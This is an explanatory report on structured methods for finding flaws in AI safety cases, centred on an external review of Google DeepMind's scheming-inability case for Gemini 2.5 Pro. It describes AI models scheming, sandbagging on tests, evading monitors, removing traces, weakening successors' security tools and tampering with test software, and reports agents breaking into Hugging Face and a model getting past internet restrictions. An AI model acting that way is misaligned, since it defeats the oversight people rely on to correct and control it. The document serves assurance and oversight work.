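# Structured methods for finding how an AI safety case could fail

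## What a safety case is and what reviewers look for in it

A safety case is an argument that uses evidence to show, step by step, why a system is safe enough for a particular purpose and setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence have written safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers, governments and academics have taken up the idea for the most capable AI models. A board of directors or a regulator may use such an argument to decide whether to build or release a system, so it matters whether anyone has looked properly for where the argument could be wrong.

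*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The scope covers who can use the model, which safeguards are running and how long the case stays valid. In the same sketch, the developer has to write a new case once the model has improved beyond a stated margin. The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives, and the system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

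A safety case has to explain why the developer's test results mean that the risk is acceptable, so good results alone are not enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments". The word "defensible" matters to a reviewer because it implies that somebody ought to challenge the argument and that it ought to hold up.

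### Where the practice comes from

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally assured safety by following specific product design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not lead companies to assess the safety of their own systems as a whole. Safety cases developed as an alternative, and according to Buhl and colleagues they have since spread to defence, aerospace, software and autonomous vehicles.

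Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they make systems safer, and such evidence is hard to get. Practitioners mostly think they help, and they are recognised best practice in the UK. Critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that a safety case can give false assurance because an adequate one is very difficult to write and to review. If they are right, a weak review may do harm by lending authority to an argument that nobody has really tested.

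### How AI developers use safety cases in late 2026

Most large AI developers already had a safety framework before anyone asked them for a safety case. A framework is a company-wide policy that names the dangerous capabilities to test for and the precautions to take when a model crosses a threshold. A safety case covers one particular system. In it, the developer has to argue that following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just report that it followed the framework. That argument includes defending the thresholds. A risk report, the form Anthropic publishes, is a developer's assessment of how much risk its models pose. The developer argues for this assessment as it would in a safety case, but does not claim to meet a preset safety level.

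OpenAI publicly took up the term after two incidents in 2026. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them had got past internet restrictions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, calls for "structured safety documentation" as a requirement before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.) Ideally this documentation would rise to the level of a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star" rather than a requirement. It concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match for models whose abilities shift with each generation.

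OpenAI's training safety guidelines say that several senior people should read the safety case and that each should be able to veto the run. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from IT之家, lists these people as the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, exercises in which participants assume that the safety case has failed and write down why. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi thought the guidelines' list a good aspiration but doubted that doing everything on it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The guidelines also leave a large gap because they stop at reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models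 safer*.

OpenAI restarted the paused training on 1 October, three days after the post. Singh's Reuters article, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, mentions additional safeguards as the condition for the restart but does not mention a written case. By 18 November the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to outside customers.

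Those descriptions are the company's own. Some outside checking began on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose work it says complements its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring subversion out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

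The newest proposal would apply to more than one company. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. They leave open who would enforce the thresholds.

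### Claims, evidence and warrants

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four categories. The simplest is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Developers can make this argument only while their models are weak enough. A control argument holds that the system has the capability but that the developer's measures keep the system from using it. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could do harm but will not. A deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. OpenAI's November description, with its sandboxes and monitors, is largely a control argument.

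*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that shows the parts of such an argument. It takes a template by Goemans and colleagues for an inability argument about cyber misuse and fills in one part with invented details. The top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One branch below it covers new types of attack. A developer cannot test a model for an attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for new attacks after release. This branch therefore does not rest on the model's inability, even though it is part of an inability argument. If the developer can react within 7 days, and if no new type of attack does more than $1 billion of damage in 7 days, the possible damage has an upper limit.

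The part about reacting in time looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer needs at most 7 days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline. |
| Sub-claim: detection | Incident monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day. |
| Sub-claim: revision | The developer revises the safety case in the light of the attack. |
| Sub-claim: shutdown | The developer takes the model offline within 1 day of the top-level safety claim becoming false. |
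| Warrant for the claim | The three steps follow each other without delay. |
| Evidence for shutdown | The developer has successfully tested its emergency protocol. |
| Warrant for that evidence | The test is representative of real conditions. |

A claim is an assertion that can be true or false, and evidence is the data that supports it. The warrant is the side-claim that makes the step from evidence to claim valid. Authors tend to leave warrants unstated. In the example, the 7-day limit allows one day for detection, five for the revision and one for shutdown. If each step uses its full allowance and the report of the attack goes unread for two days before the revision starts, every sub-claim is true but the model goes offline on day nine. The 7-day claim follows from the three sub-claims only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Stating this warrant lets a reviewer question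 whether it is plausible.

The table is based on the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, in which an "argument" is a single step. Barrett and colleagues use three types of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as with the 7 days. Evidence incorporation ties a claim at the bottom of the tree to data, as with the emergency test. Substitution replaces what matters with something people can measure. The $1 billion ceiling depends on substitution, because Barrett and colleagues estimate the losses an AI-enabled attack would cause from the losses past attacks caused.

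Reviewers have to judge decomposition and evidence by different standards. Decomposition should be deductive, so that if the sub-claims and the warrant are true, the claim must be true too. No test result can guarantee a claim about a future emergency, so reviewers ask how much the evidence should change a reasonable person's confidence in the claim. One measure Barrett and colleagues adopt is the probability of the claim given the evidence minus its probability beforehand, P(C|E) − P(C). If reviewers thought a one-day shutdown was 75% likely before the test and 80% likely after it (illustrative numbers), the test added five percentage points, and the other 75 came from what they already believed. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone, but expected if the claim were true. For detection, intelligence from criminal chat groups adds most if it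 reveals attacks that corporate security teams have missed.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Each kind of defeater is named for what it targets.

A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false. A reviewer can challenge the detection sub-claim by pointing out that attackers sometimes exploit vulnerabilities for long periods before anyone notices, and that they work hard to avoid detection. Barrett and colleagues think this doubt is quite likely to stand.

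An undermining defeater concerns the quality of the evidence. Suppose the only record of the emergency test is a summary by the team that designed the protocol, and the summary omits two earlier attempts that exceeded the time limit. The sub-claim about shutdown may still be true, but the summary is now only weak evidence for it.

A reviewer who raises an undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. The emergency test may have gone perfectly, with complete records, and still be little evidence of what would happen in a real emergency, when executives would have to switch off a profitable product under pressure. Barrett and colleagues raise this doubt, among others, about the example. It attacks the warrant that the test was representative, and attacking the warrant is the usual way to undercut a step.

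Another undercutting defeater is that the two branches count the 7 days differently. As Barrett and colleagues describe the $1 billion branch, its historical figures cover losses in the 7 days after an attack is detected. The shutdown claim's 7 days also include the time before detection. The historical figures therefore omit damage done before anyone noticed the attack, so they support the $1 billion ceiling less well than they seem to. A reader who checks each branch separately could easily miss this.

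### What happens to a doubt: Assurance 2.0 in outline

Barrett and colleagues structure their work around Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for systems in general. People writing a safety case first build the positive case, a chain of valid steps from strong evidence to the top-level claim. They then build the negative case by searching systematically for defeaters and trying to answer each one. They record any defeater they have not removed as a residual doubt, and somebody must knowingly accept its risk before the system goes into use. The aim is a justification so thorough that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision.

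If reviewers can neither confirm nor dismiss a defeater, the claim it targets is "unsupported", and so is every claim above it, including the top-level claim. One open question about detection is therefore enough to leave the developer without a case for releasing the model. The developer can change the system or the argument or, if the doubt is minor, carry it forward as residual.

This procedure is hard to apply to new types of attack. To accept a residual doubt about slow detection, someone has to estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it would do. But the developer chose monitoring because nobody can describe these attacks in advance, so nobody can estimate their harm convincingly. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem wherever developers rely on monitoring to catch unforeseen behaviour, and suggest that it may be better to argue that the surrounding systems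 could absorb the damage. They also suggest adding a category that Bloomfield and Rushby do not list, "contextual" doubt, for conditions outside the developer's control. Assurance 2.0 is far from standard practice in industry. In interviews with 19 practitioners that Barrett and colleagues cite, at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence in a safety case.

### Why authors miss the flaws in their own case

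In principle, a careful author could list the warrants and look for defeaters without outsiders, but authors have a reason to stop early. Psychologists distinguish reasoning that aims at an accurate answer from reasoning that aims at a particular answer. The second kind is usually called motivated reasoning, and a developer that writes a safety case for a product it wants to release is clearly at risk of it.

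This can happen even when everyone is honest. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and read evidence in ways that fit what one already believes, can affect the choice of test. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a team that measures a model's hacking ability on a substitute task that is unlikely to reveal it. When the model fails, the team records that it lacks the ability, and every number in the report is correct. A team that believes in its emergency protocol might likewise test it on a quiet weekday, with everyone at their desks, and see no reason to test it on a holiday weekend.

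The argument that this affects AI safety cases comes from general psychology, not from a study of AI developers at work. An example from elsewhere in engineering gives it some support. An external review of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch. A person involved in red teaming that safety case partly attributed the discovery to the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong inclination to confirm that the system was safe. This is one person's account of one case, but it fits the theory well.

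Reviewers have developed three kinds of method to catch what authors overlook. In the dialectical method, one side builds the strongest case for safety and the other looks for flaws in it. Red teaming the argument means looking for ways the safety case itself could fail, rather than attacking the AI model. The pre-mortem is one way to do this. Reviewers use scored expert elicitation for questions that no document can settle, such as whether executives would really switch off the model within a day. Experts give numerical judgements by a fixed procedure, and the organisers use a score to weight or check their answers.

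## How to set up a review, with the Google DeepMind case as example

Whoever sets up a review of a safety case has to decide who reviews it, what they may see, which decision the case supports, how much harm counts as a failure, in what order people read and talk, and how long they get. These choices come before anyone argues against the case, red teams it or asks experts for numerical estimates, and they limit what any method can find. For example, a team that sees only a published summary can't learn that the developer tested its emergency protocol on a quiet weekday.

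Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) faced all of these choices when they reviewed a safety case by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wanted to find out whether outside review of an AI safety case is worth doing, and to advise others on how to do it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, dated 27 April 2026, describes the work. Stephen Barrett is also the first author of the paper behind the 7-day example, and Robin Bloomfield is one of the two developers of Assurance 2.0, the method the team used.

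### The safety case under review

The safety case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that Google released in 2025. The case addresses scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developer did not intend and hides that it is doing so. In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its goals were bad. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the argument for a later model and lists sabotage of code, research and people's decisions as three ways a model could cause such harm.

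The argument has two branches. According to the first, a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm. One is top human-level stealth, which means getting around oversight as well as the most skilled humans could. The other is basic situational awareness, which means discovering and using relevant facts about its own deployment, such as who monitors it. According to the second branch, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. With H for "the model can cause severe harm", S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument runs:

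- Branch 1: H requires both S and A.
- Branch 2: the model lacks S, or it lacks A.
- Conclusion: not H.

The conclusion follows if both branches are true, so a reviewer has to check both. For the first branch, Google DeepMind cited expert consensus on awareness. On stealth, it argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second branch, the researchers used five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests as stand-ins for real scheming. In one stealth test, the model has to spot a chance for subversion, take it and then remove the traces.

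The "or" in the second branch makes the developer's job look easy, but this depends heavily on the first branch. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks awareness, and treats the two as independent. The probability that it has both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the first branch is false and either ability alone is enough, the relevant probability is that the model has at least one of them, which is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. The 4% is also too low if the two judgements can fail together, as they would if the model deliberately did badly on all the tests (sandbagging). The probability that it has both abilities could then be as high as 20%.

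### Which decision the case supports

Reviewers should be stricter with a safety case that someone will use to justify releasing a model than with one that researchers wrote to try out a method. Holding a research case to the release standard shows a decision-maker what it lacks, but the developer may fairly reply that they never claimed it met that standard. Reviewers can be kinder to the researchers by judging the case only as research, but then the decision-maker doesn't learn whether it is strong enough to rely on.

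Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not tell which kind of case they had, so each member wrote down what Google DeepMind might have wanted the case to do. The combined list has fourteen entries, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. The group chose the stricter standard for its review.

Google DeepMind's safety case was probably a research exercise whose results Google also used to reassure the public. Google's summary sheet for Gemini 2.5 Pro (its "model card") cites the safety case, and the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) uses the test results as evidence that the risk of severe harm is low, because the model's situational awareness is limited. But Google's safety framework of September 2025 called its approach to misalignment exploratory. Two months later, Google DeepMind wrote that it did not tie these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk,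 since research on them was at an early stage. None of these documents describes a release that depended on the safety case.

### Which harm and which system

The safety case does not define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should set the exact threshold. The reviewers answered that until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to say what scale of harm its case covers.

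The reviewers could have asked for a definition of "severe", but they had little contact with the company, so they wrote their own. They drew on New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and on the risk scale of the UK's National Protective Security Authority. They count a single incident as severe if it costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. Setting a threshold let them continue the review, but reviewers who set their own may refute a claim the developer did not make. They should therefore check which of their findings would still hold under a higher threshold.

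The wording of the main claim caused a similar problem. Google DeepMind's text is mostly about severe harm through scheming, but the top-level claim in the argument diagram covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers understood that the breadth was intentional, because Google DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The claim's certainty also differs, with "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract and "could not" in the diagram.

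The case also leaves unclear which system is supposed to be safe. It could be the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory, permissions and human overseers. The case is about "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. If engineers all over Google use the model, a single bad change could reach billions of people. The reviewers assessed severity, exposure and how easily people could control a failure, and concluded that the case needed the most rigorous kind of support. Google DeepMind had published no such assessment.

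The case was meant to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, and it specified no measurable sign that would end it sooner. The reviewers found this worrying because awareness, planning and a grasp of what other people believe make a product more useful. The developer is therefore working to add abilities that the model must lack for the case to hold.

### Who reviews

A developer can use its own staff to review a safety case. Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases (Google, 2026), and in February 2025 it described a corporate body that reviews the safety case and must approve it before general release (Google DeepMind, 2025). Internal reviewers can see confidential material and may have the power to stop a launch, but they work for a company that wants the launch to happen. Outsiders can find it hard to tell how much power these reviewers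 have. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the research organisation GovAI complains that the company does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Outsiders have less reason to want a particular answer, and Google DeepMind (2025) credited them with "fresh perspectives and diverse expertise". The six people who reviewed the scheming case came from outside Google, and their paper lists their affiliations as Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They followed advice from Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases mentioned earlier, and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a sensible way to offset an author's confirmation bias, but it biases the reviewers the other way. Decision-makers should read such a review as a list of possible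 faults, and get an overall judgement from people who were not trying to break the case.

The team had experience of safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, but for some members this was their first safety case. For teams like this, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a workshop with an outside expert in the method, then practice on a small case that another team has already reviewed, so the newcomers can compare results. They want the most experienced person to lead. They also suggest that the company, not named employees, should sign a safety case that supports a release, partly because people find it uncomfortable to criticise a colleague's work or have their own criticised.

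### What the reviewers may see

The team worked almost entirely from published documents. Before the project started, Phuong clarified what the top-level claim meant, and near the end Google DeepMind had the chance to comment on a draft. Anyone can review a safety case this way, the developer cannot delay the result, and readers can check every point against the source. But reviewers cannot tell whether the company has something that the paper leaves out. Google DeepMind may have had an unpublished list of hazards or description of the deployed system.

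The lack of contact also slowed the review. The reviewers had no description of the system, so they made their own, which lists eleven components, including memory, access controls, safety monitors, logs and the person who approves the work. Google DeepMind's tests covered essentially one of the eleven, the language model itself. The reviewers write that with close contact they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing documents and only then worked on the details.

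Reviewers can be given more access to documents or to the model, and each is useful for different things. *Gemini 2.5* reports that an outside group tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for scheming and found it about as capable of scheming as other models, and not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. That is useful evidence about the model, but it does not settle whether severe harm requires stealth. To assess the argument, reviewers need to know how the developer chose its pass marks, which safeguards were actually running and which parts of the case it considers weakest. Barrett and Bloomfield's team would also like trusted reviewers to run tests themselves, read logs and watch the monitors at work. METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, worked more closely with the developer.

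A developer can show confidential evidence to a few trusted people under an agreement, but it should still say publicly that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument. Outside testers sometimes need secrecy too, because a developer that has seen the test questions could train its model on them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which outside groups test a small Gemini model on questions hidden from the company. Keeping the questions hidden makes the test scores more trustworthy, but reviewers still have to work out whether the scores support the claim.

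### Reading order and time

The team went through the case in this order:

| Step | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|
| Background | Studied safety cases, the CAE notation and Assurance 2.0. |
| First reading | Read the case alone and wrote down their doubts and whether they thought it was complete. |
| Scope and logic | Checked the purpose, the scope and the steps of the argument. Two members took one branch each, then criticised each other's work. |
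| System model | Drew up their own description of the deployed system. |
| Risk pathways | Brainstormed ways in which severe harm could arise and worked out four of them. |
| Evidence and theory | Split up to weigh the test results, read the cited literature and look for counter-examples. |
| Counter-cases | Brainstormed arguments against the case and developed three. |

Reading alone first guards against groupthink, because people write down their doubts before a confident colleague can talk them out of them. It takes longer than reading together, and newcomers may find it harder. The reviewers likewise advise forming your own view of the risks and the weakest parts of the case before looking at the developer's. They recommend individual work followed by discussion because it worked in their experience, but they have not tried the reverse order.

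Splitting up after the first reading let people work on what they knew best, but nobody may notice a problem that spans two work streams, like the two different meanings of "7 days" in the earlier example. Having the two logic reviewers check each other's branch takes little effort and reduces this risk.

Each of the six members worked about one day a week for three months. That comes to about 78 working days, which fits the team's own estimate of about four person-months. That time covered one round of criticism, with no reply from the developer. A company about to release a model will rarely want to wait three months, and the reviewers leave open whether a faster review could work. Six people working full time could put in the same number of days in about three weeks, if the steps can run that closely together. An organiser with less time could do the first reading and the scope check,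 then stop if the case does not say what it covers.

### Does severe harm need both abilities?

The reviewers challenged the first branch by looking for ways to cause severe harm that do not need both abilities. In one scenario, which involves no deception, an engineer lets an AI coding assistant change the settings of a live system. The change passes the automatic checks, a colleague approves it without seeing the danger, and Google's cloud service fails under normal load for airlines and hospitals. In another, a model helps to write the security tools that will later guard its successor, and slightly weakens them. The reviewers think the model would probably need awareness for this, but not top human-level stealth, because people cannot closely check so much AI-written code.

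The deployment can also supply what the model lacks. Instructions, stored memory and documents may give a model facts it could not have discovered alone, and software that links its actions may combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. Google DeepMind's tests would miss this because they mostly examine the model without these additions. The reviewers devised the scenarios themselves and rated their plausibility, mostly as "medium" or "moderate", without numbers to support the ratings. But a credible scenario is enough to cast doubt on a claim that no severe harm is possible without these abilities.

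They also looked for historical evidence rebutting a claim in the first branch, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people had access to an important system whose ordinary controls failed, and the harm did not require exceptional stealth.

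Of the two incidents, only the CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The reviewers say the CrowdStrike outage cost $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but this looks like the upper end of an estimate, because the article they cite has "up to £2.3bn" in its headline. Even so, the outage refutes the claim as Google DeepMind worded it. CrowdStrike's staff made a mistake and weren't acting in secret, so the outage doesn't refute the narrower claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm on purpose and in secret. Google DeepMind could repair that part of the case by narrowing the claim, but would then need a separate argument about accidents.

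Google DeepMind's evidence for the first branch was thin. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. For the claim that harm needs awareness, the paper cites Cotra (2022) and Ngo and colleagues (2024). Both support the idea that deliberate scheming needs some awareness, but they don't establish how much, and Ngo and colleagues also discuss ways AI can go wrong without any awareness.

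### How strong the test evidence is

For the second branch, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They used five ratings: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

| Claim | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires. | Moderate |
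| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks. | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth. | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic awareness. | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks. | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient awareness. | Weak |

The ratings fall from moderate to weak where the claim moves from the tests to real deployment. The eleven awareness tests also lack variety, since nine of them require the model to realise that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model that is bad at this one thing will fail all nine, so those failures are much weaker evidence than failures on nine different tasks would be. A model might also fail because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly, even though it fully understands its situation.

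The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests convincing: the one about removing traces, and one in which the model has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system misses it. A third requires so much planning that failing it is little evidence about stealth. The reviewers judged the last two close to uninformative when they weighed the evidence, but counted them as weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim when they wrote their argument against the case. This small change shows how attacking a case can affect how people read its evidence.

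Two members did the weighing. They thought it forced them to look at the evidence from several sides, but they considered the resulting ratings "not directly useful". They left numerical estimates out of the main text because the numbers would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. The team recommends the exercise if there is time.

### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own evidence, that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote three, none of which was meant to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

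The first objection is to using test results to show that an ability is absent. It has six parts, and the reviewers hold that any one of them would be enough if it were strong. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model might be sandbagging but did nothing to rule it out. The awareness tests are narrow, and the stealth tests overlap. Tests record what a model did, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but does not act on it. Systems that could cause severe harm often have to meet a failure probability of around one in a billion, and engineers know of no way to demonstrate that by testing from the outside. Google DeepMind also gave no reason why tests alone, without other kinds of evidence, should be enough.

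The second counter-case is about human oversight. Google DeepMind never said who approves the model's work, how fast they can intervene, or who can switch it off. An AI system may produce more than people can read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that has done well so far. In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models influenced people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which supports this objection.

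In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that no set of tests can justify a deployment without evidence about how the company works. The developer may update the model after testing it. The model might tamper with the test software, or managers might weaken oversight to save money. The staff may lack the training that other industries require for safety work. Most of this would apply to any AI safety case that relies on tests of the model, so the third counter-case is the least informative about Google DeepMind's. The first is the most useful to Google DeepMind because it identifies particular tests to replace.

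### How far to trust the result

At the end of the project, the reviewers went back to the doubts they had written down at the first reading and found four significant ones that nobody had followed up:

- The case is about whether the model can scheme and leaves out how inclined it is to do so.
- It treats the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.
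- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The case claims to rest on inability, but its reliance on human oversight makes it look like a control argument.

The last doubt could have changed the whole review. If the case is partly a control argument, Google DeepMind needs evidence that its oversight works, which tests of the model's abilities cannot provide. The second counter-case comes close to this conclusion but does not include it. Any team can avoid losing a doubt this way by keeping the first list and requiring someone to close each entry before the review ends.

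It is hard to say how much the method contributed, because one team reviewed one case, and no second team read the same paper without the method. The reviewers, one of whom had helped to invent Assurance 2.0, credit it with bringing important concerns to light. But they also report that many of these concerns were already evident at the first reading, a week after the team had studied the method, and that the more experienced members spotted them more easily.

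The team's published list of twenty defeaters suggests what the outsiders added. The reviewers mark ten entries as already noted by Google DeepMind. The other ten include the overly broad top-level claim and the possibility that the deployment supplies what the model lacks. Google DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk from the ten it noted nor explained why that risk was acceptable, so they do not count as residual doubts under Assurance 2.0. This is a fair criticism of a case for releasing a model. If the paper was a research exercise, openly listing its weaknesses was about as much as anyone could ask.

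Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review, and does not mention it, but does address some of the same problems. It adds a warning level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches if it can get around "basic oversight mechanisms", a much lower bar than top human-level stealth. It also defines high-risk internal deployment, such as using a model to build internal security infrastructure or automate AI research. It still has no numerical threshold for severe harm. A model that reaches the new level will get regular risk assessments, but Google requires a safety case only at the higher levels. For this kind of risk, those levels depend on how far a model can speed up or automate AI research.

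## Arguing for and against the case

In the dialectical method, the people who write a safety case don't have to be impartial. They make the strongest argument for safety they can, and other people try to find its flaws. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where a defence lawyer doesn't have to be neutral because the prosecutor is one-sided in the opposite direction and the court hears both. They expect the two sides' biases to cancel out, or at least to correct each other substantially.

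Besides a lawyer for each side, a trial needs an independent judge or jury, a rule about who has to prove what, and usually a duty to hand over evidence. An organiser who copies only the lawyers may get a long argument that doesn't lead to a decision.

### Four stages of challenge

Barrett and colleagues propose bringing in critics who are further and further from the authors:

1. The organisation puts together a team with varied backgrounds. For the 7-day example, this means at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and specialists in advanced AI.
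2. The team meets regularly to attack its own argument and records each weakness as a defeater. Checklists, pre-mortems and searches with language models can help.
3. The organisation appoints one or more internal challengers, who know the subject but did not help to build the case.
4. Outsiders such as testing organisations, government agencies and independent researchers look for what everyone else has missed. The organisation might pay them for each flaw, as software companies do for security bugs.

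The team revises the case after each of the last three stages. This order saves money because outsiders don't spend time on mistakes that a colleague could have caught. But it also brings them in after the team has revised the case twice and may be reluctant to change its main claim. An organiser could therefore start by showing outsiders the main claim and the scope, where the Google DeepMind reviewers quickly found problems, and leave the rest for the last stage.

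No one in the four stages is responsible for deciding whether a revision has dealt with an objection, so the team ends up judging objections to its own case. Barrett and colleagues have the team add defeaters it cannot readily address to the list of residual doubts, and the team may be tempted to put every difficult objection there without getting anyone to accept the risk.

### A written protocol

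An organiser can deal with both problems by keeping a written record in which someone from neither side makes the rulings. Each dispute gets five entries:

| Entry | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Author | One claim in its exact wording, with its evidence and warrant. |
| Objection | Critic | The part under attack, the reason for doubt, the critic's own assumptions, how much of the case fails if the critic is right, and what evidence would settle the dispute. |
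| Reply | Author | New evidence, a change to the claim or the system, or a concession. |
| Ruling | Adjudicator | "Refuted", "upheld" or "undecided", with the reason. |
| Consequence | Adjudicator | The new status of the claim and of every claim above it, and who has to do what by when. |

The critic can answer the author's reply, which starts a second exchange about the same claim. The organiser should set the number of exchanges in advance so that neither side can win by wearing the other out.

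Several parts of the objection entry come from *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording defeaters on standard forms. The forms have fields for the reason behind a defeater, its assumptions and its severity. Writing down the reason is especially important when someone dismisses an objection, because reviewers can then check whether the dismissal was justified. They can use the recorded assumptions to decide when to reopen the dispute. For example, an adjudicator might dismiss a doubt about monitoring because only a few hundred customers use the model, and would have to reconsider it if the developer released the model to everyone.

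Under Assurance 2.0, a claim stands if the adjudicator refutes the objection. If the adjudicator upholds it, the claim becomes "unsupported" or "false", and Barrett and colleagues reserve "false" for defeaters they class as exact. An undecided objection also leaves the claim unsupported, so the burden of proof is on the author. In that case, the adjudicator should record why neither side prevailed, what evidence is missing, who will try to get it, and which decision has to wait for it.

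This rule gives critics a lot of power. *Certus* (2025), which describes a language for calculating confidence in such arguments, treats the credibility of a defeater as a matter of degree, so a doubt that is not very credible but cannot be ruled out lowers confidence in the claim only a little. But someone has to decide how credible the doubt is, and the two sides are unlikely to agree on that if they could not agree on whether to dismiss it. A simpler safeguard is to require critics to name the part of the argument they are attacking and give a reason, so it would not be enough to say that something might have been overlooked.

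### The 7-day claim in two disputes

The claims and opening objections below come from Barrett and colleagues. The replies, figures and rulings are invented to show how the protocol works.

The first dispute is over the author's claim that incident monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day. The critic objects that attackers sometimes exploit vulnerabilities for long periods before anyone notices. In reply, the author describes an exercise in which colleagues staged 20 attacks. Monitoring caught 19 within a day and the last on the third day. This evidence contradicts the claim, so the adjudicator upholds the objection and marks the claim as false.

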